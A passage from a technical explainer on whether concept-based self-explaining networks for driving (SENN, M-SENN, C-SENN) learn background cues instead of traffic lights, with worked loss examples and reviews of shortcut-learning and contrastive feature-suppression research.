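The paper prints the formula without the minus sign, but training would then push the concepts in the wrong direction. $P_i$ contains the pictures with the same action label as picture $i$, and the sum in the denominator also includes pictures with other labels. The product $c_i^\top c_p$ is large when the same concepts are active in both pictures, and $\tau$ sets how sharply the loss distinguishes large products from small ones.

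Suppose picture $i$ has the label "stop", and there is one other "stop" picture and one "forward" picture. If both products are equal, the loss is 0.69. With $\tau=1$, the loss falls to 0.13 if the product is 2 for the other "stop" picture and 0 for the "forward" picture. Training therefore makes the concepts more alike for pictures that call for the same action.

A concept for red lights would help with this, but so would "junction look" if most of the "stop" pictures show junctions, and nothing in the loss favours the light. Sawada and Nakamura specify only that the pictures in $P_i$ have the same label, so it is unclear how the loss treats pictures that share only some of their actions, such as one labelled "forward" and another labelled "forward" and "right".

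C-SENN uses object masks to discourage concepts from following the background. Faster R-CNN draws a box around each object it detects, and C-SENN keeps the boxes with a small margin and replaces the rest of the picture with white noise. The encoder calculates concept values for both the original and the masked picture. Sawada and Nakamura include the masked version in $P_i$, so the supervised contrastive loss also makes the concept values of the two versions more similar.

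The Barlow Twins loss, named after an earlier method for learning image features without labels, compares the two versions concept by concept. It starts from

$$R_{jk}=\frac{\sum_i c_{j,i}\,c^{\text{mask}}_{k,i}}{\sqrt{\sum_i c_{j,i}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i \big(c^{\text{mask}}_{k,i}\big)^2}},$$

where $c_{j,i}$ is the value of concept $j$ in picture $i$, and $c^{\text{mask}}_{k,i}$ is the value of concept $k$ in its masked version. The loss is

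$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}}=\sum_j(1-R_{jj})^2+\lambda\sum_j\sum_{k\neq j}R_{jk}^2.$$

The left-hand sum is small when each concept has the same pattern of values with and without the background, and the right-hand sum is small when concepts don't duplicate each other.

Suppose "junction look" has the values 0.9, 0.8, 0.1 and 0.2 in four pictures, and 0.3 in all four once noise has replaced the asphalt and the buildings. Then $R_{jj}$ is 0.82 and the penalty is about 0.03. A concept for traffic lights would have nearly the same values in both versions, as long as the detector finds the lights, so its penalty would be close to zero. The loss therefore favours the light, but not by much in this example. The formula doesn't subtract each concept's average first, so two sets of positive values can match fairly well even if one no longer distinguishes the pictures.

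The complete loss for C-SENN is

$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_i\big(\mathcal{L}_y+\beta\mathcal{L}_\theta+\lambda_{\text{SCL}}\mathcal{L}_{\text{SCL}}\big)+\lambda_{\text{BT}}\mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}}.$$

The method keeps M-SENN's task loss and stability loss. Sawada and Nakamura set $\lambda_{\text{SCL}}$ to 1, $\lambda_{\text{BT}}$ to 0.001 and $\beta$ to 0.01. They gave the model 21 concepts to match the number of human labels, although the model never receives those labels. The masks affect only training, and in use the model receives the full image.

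This kind of mask separates detected objects from everything else, which is different from separating causes from spurious cues. The boxes keep parked cars, people on the pavement, and a queue in the next lane. The noise removes lane markings and open road, although "Solid line on the left" and "Road is clear" are on the list of valid reasons. The model can only keep a concept for a clear road if the other losses outweigh the effect of the masks.

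### What C-SENN achieved

Sawada and Nakamura compare C-SENN with M-SENN, a CBM, and a "vanilla" network that has no concept layer. The scores are F1.

| Model | Forward | Stop | Right | Left | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No concept layer | 0.540 | 0.666 | 0.110 | 0.151 | 0.367 |
| M-SENN | 0.705 | 0.727 | 0.339 | 0.385 | 0.539 |
| CBM | 0.795 | 0.732 | 0.431 | 0.483 | 0.610 |
| C-SENN | 0.772 | 0.744 | 0.486 | 0.469 | 0.618 |

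They conclude that generating concepts improves accuracy. However, the network without concepts is a weak baseline. Its average is far below the 0.55 that always answering "yes" would get, and close to the 0.392 that Xu and colleagues report for a standard image network, ResNet-101. Xu and colleagues' own network, which had no concept layer, reached 0.632 when trained on actions alone, slightly more than C-SENN. It also used features of individual objects, so that comparison isn't fair either, but it shows that a network can do well on these pictures without a concept layer.

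C-SENN's lead of 0.008 over the CBM is too small to mean much without repeated runs. Its improvement over M-SENN is larger, 0.079 on average, and comes mostly from turns. The score for "stop", the action that depends most on red lights, rose by only 0.017.

That is surprising if M-SENN's concepts left out the lights and C-SENN's included them. Perhaps the scene and the traffic predict "stop" nearly as well as the lights do in both the training and test pictures, since all the pictures come from the same selection of busy streets. Information about the lights could also have reached M-SENN's predictions through its weights. Or C-SENN's new concept may respond to the presence of a traffic light without distinguishing red from green. The F1 scores are compatible with all three explanations.

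The evidence on what the concepts respond to consists mainly of Grad-CAM heat maps for a few example pictures, and such maps can be misleading. One C-SENN map highlights a traffic signal, while the corresponding M-SENN map does not. Sawada and Nakamura also tried a version with the supervised contrastive loss but not the Barlow Twins loss. Its concepts covered smaller regions than M-SENN's, and one highlighted signals and signs. With both losses, the regions were smaller still, and one concept highlighted the right-hand side of each object and another the foot. Sawada and Nakamura suggest that the right-hand sides help with right turns and the feet with moving forward and stopping.

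It is hard to see these as concepts a person would name. Sawada and Nakamura found little correlation between C-SENN's concepts and the 21 human labels, which they take as a sign that the model might reveal new insights about driving. That is possible, but one would also expect a weak correlation from concepts that mix several things together, or from a traffic-light concept that is equally active for red and green. They report that many concepts still spread over several objects and leave this for future work.

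Some of the units respond to the whole picture in scenes with few obstacles and good visibility. Sawada and Nakamura compare this to the way people take in the entire view when the road is clear. That could be right, since a clear road is a valid reason to move forward. But a concept for wide, bright streets could produce the same heat map, and it would be a poor reason to move forward if a pedestrian stepped out. Distinguishing a clear-road concept from a bright-street concept would require pictures of bright streets with something in the way.

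The size of the regions also depends on how many concepts the model has. Sawada and Nakamura show that the heat maps cover larger areas with ten concepts than with 21. A broad heat map may therefore mean only that the model had too few concepts to divide up the scene.

### How the survey's account differs from the paper

Sinha and Zhang present C-SENN as showing that unlabelled concepts pick up spurious correlations, but their summary differs from the original C-SENN paper on the main points.

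| In the survey | In the C-SENN paper |
|---|---|
| Background features dominate | An example heat map, and a judgement that M-SENN's concepts are hard to interpret |
| Red lights and stop-lights are ignored | No count of how often M-SENN's concepts respond to lights |
| Dataset bias is the cause | The discriminator doesn't keep similar pictures close together |
| Contrastive learning partly solves the problem | Smaller highlighted regions and a higher F1, with no test on changed backgrounds |

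The survey's reading is a reasonable guess, since an unlabelled concept whose heat map covers half a street may well be responding to the type of street. But Sawada and Nakamura did not measure how much of each concept's activity comes from the background, so their paper does not establish that the background dominates. Concepts can also be hard to interpret for other reasons, such as the mixture of signs, signals and cars in CBM-AUC.

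They also never tested a background shift, such as red lights on quiet roads or green lights at large junctions. BDD-OIA's test pictures come from the same selection as its training pictures, so a shortcut could raise the test score.

C-SENN, the proposed remedy, drops M-SENN's discriminator, adds two losses and object masks, and seems to use 21 concepts instead of 30. Sawada and Nakamura don't report a run of C-SENN without the masks. Their version without the Barlow Twins loss doesn't isolate the effect of the masks either, because they don't specify whether its other contrastive loss still used masked pictures. The sharper heat maps could therefore come from the contrastive losses, the masks, or both.

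### Object labels inside the detector

Like M-SENN, C-SENN starts from the features of a detector trained on labelled objects, first in COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, and then in BDD100K. In C-SENN, the detector also determines which parts of the picture the masks keep. A concept that highlights a traffic signal is therefore less of a discovery, because the detector has already learned where the signals are.

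Sinha, Xiong and Zhang (2024), in *A Self-explaining Neural Architecture for Generalizable Concept Learning*, describe the detector as a form of weak supervision that is very specific to driving datasets, and conclude that the approach does not generalise. Two of them later wrote the survey, which lists object detectors as part of C-SENN's remedy.

They are right about the supervision, and the experiment with Inception-v3 suggests that it matters. CBM-AUC lost much of its accuracy and its sensible heat maps without the detector. But M-SENN's concepts were hard to interpret even though it started from the same detector features, so good features are not enough on their own. The claim that the method can't generalise is stronger than the evidence, since Sinha and colleagues did not try it with a detector for another subject. The method would probably transfer to other photographs of common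 objects, but it would be much harder to use where nobody has trained a detector for the relevant features, or where the decisive evidence has no clear outline.

### Later evidence from driving models

A limited search found no later study that measures whether a driving network's unlabelled concepts follow the background instead of traffic lights. Several recent studies address parts of the question.

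*Soft Ontology Priors over Latent Concept Posteriors for Weakly Supervised Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (2026) uses the most similar data, a version of BDD-OIA with six traffic concepts and a single label for stop or go. A fixed rule that derives "stop" from the six human-labelled concepts agrees with the dataset's stop labels 97.1% of the time, so the concepts contain nearly all the information needed to predict the label. But learning the concepts from the label works badly. This can happen without any influence from the background, because the label barely constrains what the six concepts become. For instance, a model could confuse a pedestrian with a red light and still correctly output "stop".

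In *Driving through the Concept Gridlock*, Echterhoff, Yan and colleagues (2023) built a driving model from scene descriptions. They collected the descriptions from GPT-3.5 and from nuScenes, a dataset of city driving, and scored each camera picture by how well it matched each description. The model used 643 such scores to predict the steering angle and the distance to the car ahead. On a dataset of mostly motorway driving, its average distance error was 0.97, compared with 3.79 when they used ordinary image features from a ResNet in the same setup. Its steering error was higher, at 0.7 against 0.03. Descriptions of a whole scene can therefore be useful for some driving tasks. Since the concepts were named in advance and include things like "clear skies", the experiment can't show which concepts a network would learn by itself.

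Motzkus and Bernhard (2026), in *Driving the Wrong Way*, searched for unlabelled concepts inside finished driving models, which take camera pictures and score possible routes. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the layer just before the scores. To find out whether concept $i$ affects score $h$, they replaced its value with its average over the dataset and measured the change:

$$I_{h,i}=\mathbb{E}_z\Big[\big|f_h(z)-f_h\big(z^{(i\leftarrow\bar z_i)}\big)\big|\Big].$$

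Here $z$ is the list of concept values and $f_h(z)$ is the resulting score. Changing a concept and recording the result gives better evidence of its influence than a heat map does. When Motzkus and Bernhard suppressed concepts that they had linked to errors, the models avoided more collisions and complied better with traffic lights, without retraining. They take this as evidence that the concepts influence the models' decisions. But a harmful concept isn't necessarily a background concept, and the sparse autoencoder can't have caused the errors because it found these concepts after training.

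The most direct test of scene against object comes from driving models without a concept layer. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, tested six released models on 246 street scenes with a pedestrian near the car's path. They made two edited copies of each scene, one with the pedestrian painted out and one with the picture darkened and tinted to resemble night. Then they measured how far each edit moved the planned route over the next 2.5 seconds:

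$$F=\bar D(X^O,X^R),\qquad I=\bar D(X^O,X^N).$$

In every model, giving the picture night-style lighting moved the planned route further on average than removing the pedestrian did. Removing the pedestrian had the larger effect in only 4% to 23% of scenes.

The car was standing still in most of the recordings, so Yang, Huang and colleagues also ran the models with its speed set to 4 and 8 metres per second. Across all speeds, the route planned without the pedestrian would have come within a metre of that person in 787 cases. When the pedestrian was present, the planned route actually avoided them in 15 of those cases, or 1.9%.

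These numbers are alarming, but they don't quite show that the models follow the background. The lighting edit changes every pixel, including those of the pedestrian, and a separate detector no longer found the pedestrian in about 10% of the darkened pictures. A careful driver might slow down at night too. The models only planned routes for recorded pictures and didn't drive them or see the results, and one model had learned entirely in simulation. The study also didn't test traffic lights. Still, a change in the overall look of the scene influenced these models more than a small decisive object did.

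Driving models can also take shortcuts unrelated to the scenery. *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) describes two vision-language models that correctly plan to stay stopped at a red light while people are crossing. After a change to the input text, their planned routes shift sideways, although one model's written reasoning still cites the red light and the pedestrians as reasons to stay stopped. *CausalVAD* (2026) deals with two other shortcuts on nuScenes: treating straight driving as the default and relying on the car's own speed. A stationary car usually stays stationary for a moment, so a model could predict "stop" from the car's speed without using the picture. M-SENN and C-SENN received only single pictures, so they could not use this shortcut.

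*Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026) describes shortcut learning as an open problem in driving models that go straight from sensor data to a driving plan. It adds that standard driving scores are unsuitable for analysing a model's internal reasoning. *RedLight-VLA* (2026) illustrates the difficulty. Its changes are meant to help a driving model connect its plans to traffic rules. The model's overall error fell by 0.0713 on pictures with traffic lights, from 0.7286 to 0.6573, and by 0.0707 on pictures without them. With the car stationary and a light in view, the error did not fall. These averages therefore give no evidence that the model improved by making better use of the lights.

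*DriveZero* (2026) has a clearer result because it measures red-light violations separately. Its driving policy receives the state of each light as an input, so it doesn't have to find the light in a picture. Adding this input raised the policy's scores in all six evaluation settings. An extra reward for obeying red lights then cut the violation rate from 3.88% to 2.03% but lowered all six scores. The benchmark, nuPlan, doesn't count traffic-light violations, so a policy can score higher while running more red lights.

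## Why large scene features win over small decisive objects

The driving experiments don't explain why an unlabelled concept would follow the street instead of the traffic light. Size could be a reason, since the street fills most of a dashboard picture and the light almost none of it, but its effect depends on the training loss, and for one kind of loss it may not matter at all. The table lists three possible causes of concepts following the scene, and the models each applies to.

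| Pressure | SENN | M-SENN | C-SENN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redrawing the picture | Yes, through the decoder | No | No |
| Predicting the action from cues that are easy to read | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Telling pictures apart | No separate loss for it | Yes, through the discriminator | Partly, through the supervised contrastive loss |

### Redrawing the picture

Many reconstruction losses add up the squared error of every pixel, so an object's weight in the loss is proportional to its area. In a 1280 by 720 dashboard camera image, a traffic light 20 pixels wide and 50 pixels high covers 1,000 of the 921,600 pixels, or 0.11%.

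Suppose each pixel has a single brightness between 0 and 1. If the decoder replaces the light with the wall behind it and is off by 0.5 on each of those pixels, the squared error is 0.25 per pixel, or 250 over the light's 1,000 pixels. If the copy is off by 0.1 everywhere else, the rest of the picture adds 0.01 per pixel, or about 9,206 in total. Suppose also that the concepts can either keep the light or reduce the background's squared error by 3%. Improving the background removes about 276 from the total and losing the light adds 250, so the loss is lower without the light.

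The break-even point is an improvement of about 2.7%. For a closer light that appears twice as wide and twice as high, it would be about 11%. Getting the colour wrong carries a smaller penalty than leaving out the light, because only the lamps change. But for a driver, a green light drawn in place of a red one is at least as bad as no light.

The trade-off arises only if the concept layer is too small to encode both the light and the better background, which is likely when it has a few dozen numbers to describe a whole street.

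A well-known observation of this kind comes from *World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018), which trained programs to play a car-racing game and a version of the shooting game Doom. It used a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each picture into a short list of numbers and redraws the picture from them, with a penalty that limits how much information the list can hold. The autoencoder received no information about the score. It compressed frames of 64 by 64 pixels into 32 numbers for the racing game and 64 for Doom. At that resolution, the traffic light in the example would be about one pixel wide and four high.

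In Doom, the autoencoder reproduced the detailed brick patterns on the side walls, which don't matter for the game, but didn't always get the number of monsters right. In the racing game, it failed to reproduce tiles on the road, although the player earns its reward by visiting tiles. Ha and Schmidhuber conclude that unsupervised learning can't identify what will be useful for a task. They suggest that training the autoencoder together with a network that predicts rewards might help.

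A single brick is small, but the pattern covers whole walls, so the observation fits the arithmetic. It is still only an observation, because the bricks and the tiles come from different games and separately trained autoencoders, so no single network kept one and dropped the other. The programs also played well despite the missing details. The racing program averaged 906 points and the Doom program survived for about 1,100 time steps, above the 900 points and 750 time steps needed to solve the games. A network can lose relevant details and still do its job if what remains is sufficient, though a lost traffic light would be harder to make up for.

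More systematic evidence comes from *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2024), which divided small photographs into components according to how much of the variation between pixels each one explains. A network classified 45% of the test pictures correctly when given only the components that explain the most variation, 90% of the total, and 55% when given only those that explain the least, 20% of the total. So the components that matter most for redrawing a picture were less useful for recognising what was in it.

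They also analysed a simplified network that predicts labels and redraws its input at the same time. If $X$ holds the pictures and $Y$ the labels, its loss is

$$\|W^\top V^\top X-Y\|_F^2+\lambda\,\|Z^\top V^\top X-X\|_F^2.$$

Here $V$ is the encoder, $W$ predicts the labels and $Z$ reconstructs the images. SENN also combines a task loss with a reconstruction loss, although its networks are not linear. When $\lambda$ is zero, the best encoder is the one that gives the most accurate label predictions. As $\lambda$ grows, the encoder moves towards the components with the most variation, whatever the labels are. SENN's concepts should therefore follow the scenery more closely when the reconstruction loss has more weight.

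Reconstruction and recognition do not always conflict. Balestriero and LeCun found that the two goals largely agree for pictures without a background, even when the encoder compresses each picture to a fifth of its size. Backgrounds, higher resolution and finer classes reduce this agreement, and dashboard pictures have at least the first two. Autoencoders also learn the components useful for recognition late in training, so stopping early makes the problem worse. Even accurate reconstruction doesn't guarantee useful features. On a ten-class version of ImageNet, networks with the same reconstruction error ranged from 50% to almost 90% accuracy.

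These experiments are about variation in general, not small objects. The fine texture of a large animal also varies little from pixel to pixel and could account for much of the result. The experiments support the claim that redrawing and recognising need different information, but not the exact trade-off in the traffic-light example.

None of this can explain the driving result. M-SENN has no decoder, so it does not reconstruct the wall behind the light. It also starts from object-detector features, and the light's share of those could be very different from 0.11%. The reconstruction argument applies to the original SENN, which couldn't run on dashboard pictures.

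### Ease of reading

Every model in the table has a task loss, which can favour the scene even without a decoder. A cue helps lower this loss only if it matches the correct action and the network reads it correctly.

Suppose "stop" and "go" are equally common. The context, meaning the look of the junction and the traffic, matches the correct action 90% of the time, and the network reads it correctly 99% of the time. The light matches the correct action 98% of the time, but it is small and sometimes partly hidden, so the network reads it correctly only 80% of the time. A prediction is right if the cue matches and the reading is correct, or if both are wrong and the errors cancel:

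$$\text{context: }0.90\times0.99+0.10\times0.01=0.892$$

$$\text{light: }0.98\times0.80+0.02\times0.20=0.788$$

With room for only one concept, training would therefore select the context, even though the light is the better guide to the correct action.

Adding a second concept for the light doesn't change the accuracy. If the two cues go wrong independently, they disagree in about 27% of pictures, and the context is right in 69% of those. The best rule is then to follow the context every time, so accuracy stays at 89.2%.

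The light still helps the network set its confidence. When the two cues agree, the prediction is right 97% of the time, so the network can output a high probability, and it can output a lower one when they disagree. This reduces log-loss, which penalises confident mistakes heavily, from 0.342 to 0.272. Sawada and Nakamura trained M-SENN on the driving actions with a loss of this type, so representing the light could have reduced the training loss even if accuracy did not require it.

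Now suppose the car moves to a city where the context no longer goes with the action.

| Pictures | Context only | Light only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like the training pictures | 89.2% | 78.8% | 89.2% |
| Context uninformative | 50% | 78.8% | 50% |

The network with both concepts does no better than the one without the light, because it still follows the context whenever the light and the context disagree. So finding a traffic-light concept inside a network doesn't show that the network will follow the light. But if the network read the light correctly more than about 91% of the time, the light would be the better cue, and the best rule would follow it in every disagreement.

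In this example, the network reads the light poorly, so relying on the context is the best it can do on its training pictures. According to *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023), real networks rely on easily extracted features more than the best possible classifier would. The paper distinguishes a feature's predictivity, or how often it matches the label, from its availability, or how easily a network can extract and use it, and measures the excess reliance on available features.

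For their main experiment they generated artificial data from two hidden values, a core value $z_c$ and a shortcut value $z_s$. Each input is a list of 100 numbers,

$$x=\alpha_s w_s z_s+\alpha_c w_c z_c,$$

where $w_s$ and $w_c$ are random directions, and the amplifications $\alpha_s$ and $\alpha_c$ set how strongly each value appears. No noise hides either value, so a network could in principle recover both.

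When two features were equally predictive, the networks relied too much on the more available one. If the difference in availability was large enough, they did so even when the more available feature was less predictive. In one case, the less available feature matched the label 90% of the time and the more available one 85%, but the more available one was amplified 64 times as much. A single nonlinear hidden layer was enough to produce this bias, and the bias increased with the number of layers. Networks with no nonlinear step were relatively unbiased.

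Hermann and colleagues then repeated the experiment with pictures of a circle and a square, whose colours encoded the two values. They varied availability by changing how many pixels each shape covered. A ResNet-18, a small image network, relied too much on the larger shape, even when the smaller one was more predictive. The researchers suggest this may explain why networks use backgrounds instead of smaller foreground objects.

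Their theory gives a rough idea of the exchange rate between the two properties. For a simplified network with one nonlinear hidden layer, they calculate how sensitive its output is to the availability of each feature. The difference between the two sensitivities, $\zeta_1$ and $\zeta_2$, is

$$|\zeta_1|-|\zeta_2|\;\propto\;(r_1r_2)^8\,(r_1^2-r_2^2),\qquad r_i=a_i\mu_i,$$

where $a_i$ is the availability of feature $i$ and $\mu_i$ rises with its predictivity. The feature with the larger product $r_i$ has more influence. A predictivity of 90% corresponds to a $\mu$ of 1.28, and 98% corresponds to 2.05. By this formula, the context in the driving example would overtake the light as soon as it was 1.6 times as available. The formula comes from several approximations, and the difference first appears in a ninth derivative, so it indicates a direction and not the size of the effect.

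Hermann and colleagues also tested backgrounds directly, on pictures from Waterbirds. They kept the bird's predictivity at 99% and raised the background's. Accuracy on pictures where bird and background pointed to different labels fell much further than an optimal classifier's would have. It recovered when they made the bird larger, removed patches of the background or removed the background's colour. These changes make the background harder to use without altering how often it matches the label, so this is the best evidence here that the extent of a background matters.

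Availability is less well defined than predictivity. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) lists several rival accounts of what makes a feature easy to learn. One defines simple features as coarse patterns, another as features that can be read from the untrained network with a linear formula, and another as features with a short description. If researchers call a feature available just because networks use it, they can't then cite availability to explain why networks use it. Hermann and colleagues avoid this circularity by first changing a property such as size and then measuring what the network relies on.

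The two properties are also hard to separate outside artificial data. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) proposes a numerical measure of availability and reports that a shortcut's availability rises with its correlation with the correct label. On Waterbirds, the measure was higher for one shortcut than for the true bird label. It was lower for another shortcut, which the network learned more slowly, so a low score doesn't rule out a shortcut.

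How this applies to M-SENN depends on the detector. Detector training should make objects, including traffic lights, easier to read than they are in raw pixels. That would explain why Sawada and Nakamura's results got so much worse when they replaced the detector with an ImageNet network. But M-SENN uses a summary of the whole scene, which a small light may barely affect. A single layer then converts the summary into concept values, while the network that computes the weights has three layers. If reading the light takes several steps, the light can influence the weights more easily than the concepts.

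Sawada and Nakamura compare their combined model with another group's object-centred driving model, which uses features of individual objects. The object-centred model has an average F1 of 0.699, higher than either their combined model or M-SENN, and they suggest adding such local features to their own method. But the object-centred model also differs in other ways, and it predicts actions and reasons side by side without passing through concepts. In Xu and colleagues' tests, object features alone did worse than the whole scene. It is plausible that the scene summary makes lights hard to read, but this is untested.

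### Telling pictures apart

A small calculation shows which concepts help M-SENN's discriminator to match concept values with the right picture. Let $q$ be the probability that the concept values of one picture are also compatible with the features of an unrelated picture. For a compatible pair, the output that minimises M-SENN's discriminator loss is $1/(1+q)$, and for an incompatible pair it is zero. The average loss is then

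$$\Big(\frac{q}{1+q}\Big)^2+q\Big(\frac{1}{1+q}\Big)^2=\frac{q}{1+q}.$$

Suppose each concept holds one yes-or-no fact that is true of half the pictures, and the facts are independent of each other.

| What the concepts contain | $q$ | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 0.500 |
| Whether the light is red | 1/2 | 0.333 |
| Five facts about the scene | 1/32 | 0.030 |
| Five facts about the scene, and the light | 1/64 | 0.015 |

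The state of a traffic light lowers the loss by 0.167 on its own, but by only 0.015 once five facts about the scene are included. The calculation doesn't depend on area, so a small object can be as useful as a large one if it varies as much between pictures. The scene has the advantage because it supplies many facts that vary, including the weather, the time of day, the width of the road and the type of building. A traffic light's state supplies only one or two, and many pictures have no light at all.

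Contrastive learning creates a similar pressure, and researchers have studied it much more closely than M-SENN's discriminator. In SimCLR, a widely used method, the computer makes two altered versions of each picture by cropping it and changing its colours at random. The network then learns to match each version with its partner among the versions of all the other pictures in the batch. For version $i$ with partner $j$, the loss is

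$$\ell_i=-\log\frac{\exp(s_{ij}/\tau)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp(s_{ik}/\tau)},$$

where $s_{ij}$ measures how similar the network's outputs are for the two versions, and $\tau$, called the temperature, works as it does in C-SENN's loss. The two versions often share a background, so the background helps to match them. As *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) points out, nothing in the standard method explicitly teaches the network to ignore it.

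Chen, Luo and Li (2020) ran the clearest experiment on size in *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses*. They placed two handwritten digits on a 112 by 112 pixel canvas. One digit was always 20 by 20 pixels, and the other ranged from 20 by 20 to 80 by 80. After training, they tested how well a linear classifier could recognise the small digit from the network's features. The table gives its accuracy in per cent.

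| Size of the other digit | 20 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised training | 99.1 | 99.2 | 99.2 | 99.1 | 99.0 |
| SimCLR, $\tau=0.05$ | 97.8 | 96.2 | 96.5 | 88.5 | 39.9 |
| SimCLR, $\tau=0.2$ | 98.7 | 98.3 | 87.5 | 24.9 | 20.3 |
| Untrained network | 16.5 | 16.6 | 16.6 | 16.6 | 16.5 |

At the higher temperature, the small digit had almost disappeared from the features once the other digit was three times as wide. Researchers call it feature suppression when a network learns some of the useful features in its input and ignores others. The small digit covers about 3% of the canvas, far more than the traffic light's 0.11% in the earlier example.

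SimCLR can learn small things. When Chen and colleagues put eight digits of equal size on the canvas, the features were good enough to recognise a single digit about 99% of the time. On ordinary photographs, SimCLR also learned features for parts of objects, such as parts of a dog's face. Problems appeared when one object dominated the canvas.

Supervised training kept the small digit, but task labels might not do the same for a traffic light. The supervised network had digit labels, so its loss depended directly on the digits. M-SENN's task labels don't include the light, and many of them can be predicted well from context.

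Other experiments confirm that size is not the essential factor. Chen and colleagues added channels to each picture that carried a random number, the same in both versions of the picture. A few bits of this number were enough to stop SimCLR from learning useful features of the picture itself. SimCLR can use the number to identify each picture in the batch, so learning other features does little to reduce its loss. A larger batch helps little, because the required batch size grows exponentially with the number of bits. *Zero-Flow Encoders* (2026) reports a similar result with a small watermark in the top-left corner, different for every picture. SimCLR's loss quickly fell to zero, but declined much more slowly without the watermark.

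The random number barely harmed a variational autoencoder, because a network that must reconstruct every pixel has to encode more than what identifies the picture. Reconstruction and contrastive learning can therefore both miss a traffic light, but for different reasons. When Sawada and Nakamura replaced SENN's decoder with a discriminator, they stopped training the network to reconstruct large areas and started training it to recognise individual pictures.

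Lowering the loss further doesn't reliably solve the problem. *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?* (2021) shows that a network can minimise a standard contrastive loss and still suppress features. Which features it learns depends heavily on which pictures it has to match and which it has to tell apart, but changing the pictures often improves one feature at the expense of another. *Learning the Unlearned* (2024) reviews other causes, including the temperature and alterations to the pictures that destroy a feature a later task needs.

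Much of this evidence comes from artificial pictures, as *Discriminative Axis, Not Data Volume* (2026) notes of the two best-known studies. *CytoNet* (2025) provides an example from real data, using microscope images of human brain tissue. For four randomly chosen images, the researchers looked up the images that a SimCLR network treated as most similar. The matches shared the general look of the tissue and the pattern of blood vessels, but often came from a different brain area. Four cases are only an illustration, but they resemble the driving problem in that the network groups pictures by overall appearance and loses the distinction that matters to an expert.

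*Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) cites earlier evidence that contrastive training leads image networks to associate objects with their backgrounds. In its own experiments with CLIP and SigLIP 2, a newer model of the same kind, a picture's features are close to the sum of one part for the object and one for the background. A simple concept could therefore easily detect the background, but it could also detect the object without the background. What it responds to depends on the later training.

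Contrastive methods still have this problem. *Fisher Contrastive Learning to Mitigate Feature Suppression* (October 2026) tries to reduce it for the diagnosis of a form of leukaemia. The paper defines suppression relative to a chosen set of target features, so someone must decide what a representation should contain before judging what it has lost. For a driving network, that set would include the state of the traffic light, but nobody specifies such a set when the concepts have no labels.

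All of this applies to M-SENN only by analogy. Its discriminator compares concepts with the features of the same unaltered picture, and it trains alongside a task loss, which SimCLR lacks. The task loss helps the model learn a small object that matters, such as the light, only to the extent that the object improves the predicted action. That improvement may be very small once the context is known.

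Even so, the need to tell pictures apart explains the driving result better than reconstruction does. It affects M-SENN directly, and it applies even when the starting features represent small objects well. It also fits Sawada and Nakamura's suspicion that the discriminator made the concepts hard to interpret. If this explanation is right, we would expect C-SENN's sharper heat maps, but C-SENN changed several things at once. Isolating the discriminator's effect would require comparing two copies of M-SENN that differ only in whether they have one.

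## Why task labels cannot separate an object from its usual surroundings

Even if a network could detect a traffic light as easily as the junction around it, the task labels would not make it represent the two as separate concepts. This is because a SENN can mix its concepts in infinitely many ways without changing any prediction.

### The same prediction from mixed concepts

A SENN predicts $f(x)=\theta(x)^\top c(x)$, the weighted sum of its concept values. Take any fixed invertible matrix $A$ with one row and one column per concept, and define new concepts and weights:

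$$\tilde c(x)=A\,c(x),\qquad \tilde\theta(x)=(A^{-1})^\top\theta(x).$$

Each new concept is a mixture of the old ones, and the new weights compensate exactly:

$$\tilde\theta^\top\tilde c=\theta^\top A^{-1}A\,c=\theta^\top c=f.$$

The task loss therefore stays the same, whatever the labels are. The stability loss compares the gradient of $f$, which hasn't changed, with the weights multiplied by the concepts' rates of change, and that product doesn't change either:

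$$\tilde\theta^\top J^{\tilde c}=\theta^\top A^{-1}A\,J^{c}=\theta^\top J^{c}.$$

A flexible decoder can undo the mixing before it reconstructs the image, by computing $g(A^{-1}\tilde c)$, and a discriminator can do the same before it compares concepts with features. M-SENN doesn't need extra flexibility for this. Sawada and Nakamura compute the concepts with a single linear layer, and the networks for the weights and the discriminator also have linear layers next to the concepts, so changing the numbers in those three layers is enough. With 30 concepts, $A$ has 900 entries.

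Take two concepts, "red light" and "junction", each with the value 1 if present and 0 if not. A careful model gives the red light a weight of 4 for "stop" and the junction a weight of 0. Now mix them with

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}0.7&0.3\\0.3&0.7\end{pmatrix},\qquad (A^{-1})^\top=\begin{pmatrix}1.75&-0.75\\-0.75&1.75\end{pmatrix}.$$

The weights become 7 and −3.

| Picture | Red light, junction | Total for "stop" | Mixture 1, mixture 2 | Total for "stop" |
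|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red light at a junction | 1, 1 | 4 | 1.0, 1.0 | 7.0 − 3.0 = 4 |
| Red light on a plain road | 1, 0 | 4 | 0.7, 0.3 | 4.9 − 0.9 = 4 |
| Green light at a junction | 0, 1 | 0 | 0.3, 0.7 | 2.1 − 2.1 = 0 |
| Plain road, no light | 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |

Both models make the same predictions for every picture, including pictures from a new city. Mixing therefore makes the explanation worse but doesn't make the model less robust. A model that stops only for red lights could still have a concept whose heat map covers both the light and the junction.

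But the mixing can cause harm when someone acts on the explanation. An engineer might decide that mixture 2 is mostly about junctions and delete it as a background concept. The total for a green light at a junction would then rise from 0 to 2.1. Deleting the concept would therefore create the dependence on junctions that the engineer wanted to remove.

A separate ambiguity does affect predictions, and it comes from the training pictures. Suppose that every junction in them has a red light and no red light appears anywhere else. The two unmixed concepts then always have the same value, so the weights on the light and the junction can be 4 and 0, 0 and 4, or 2 and 2 without changing the total for "stop" in any training picture. At a junction with a green light, the three versions give totals of 0, 4 and 2. Task labels can't distinguish between them, because no training picture shows a junction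 without a red light or a red light without a junction. If a few pictures do, their labels fit the light better, but a network that detects junctions more easily may still rely on the junction.

### Rules that limit the mixing

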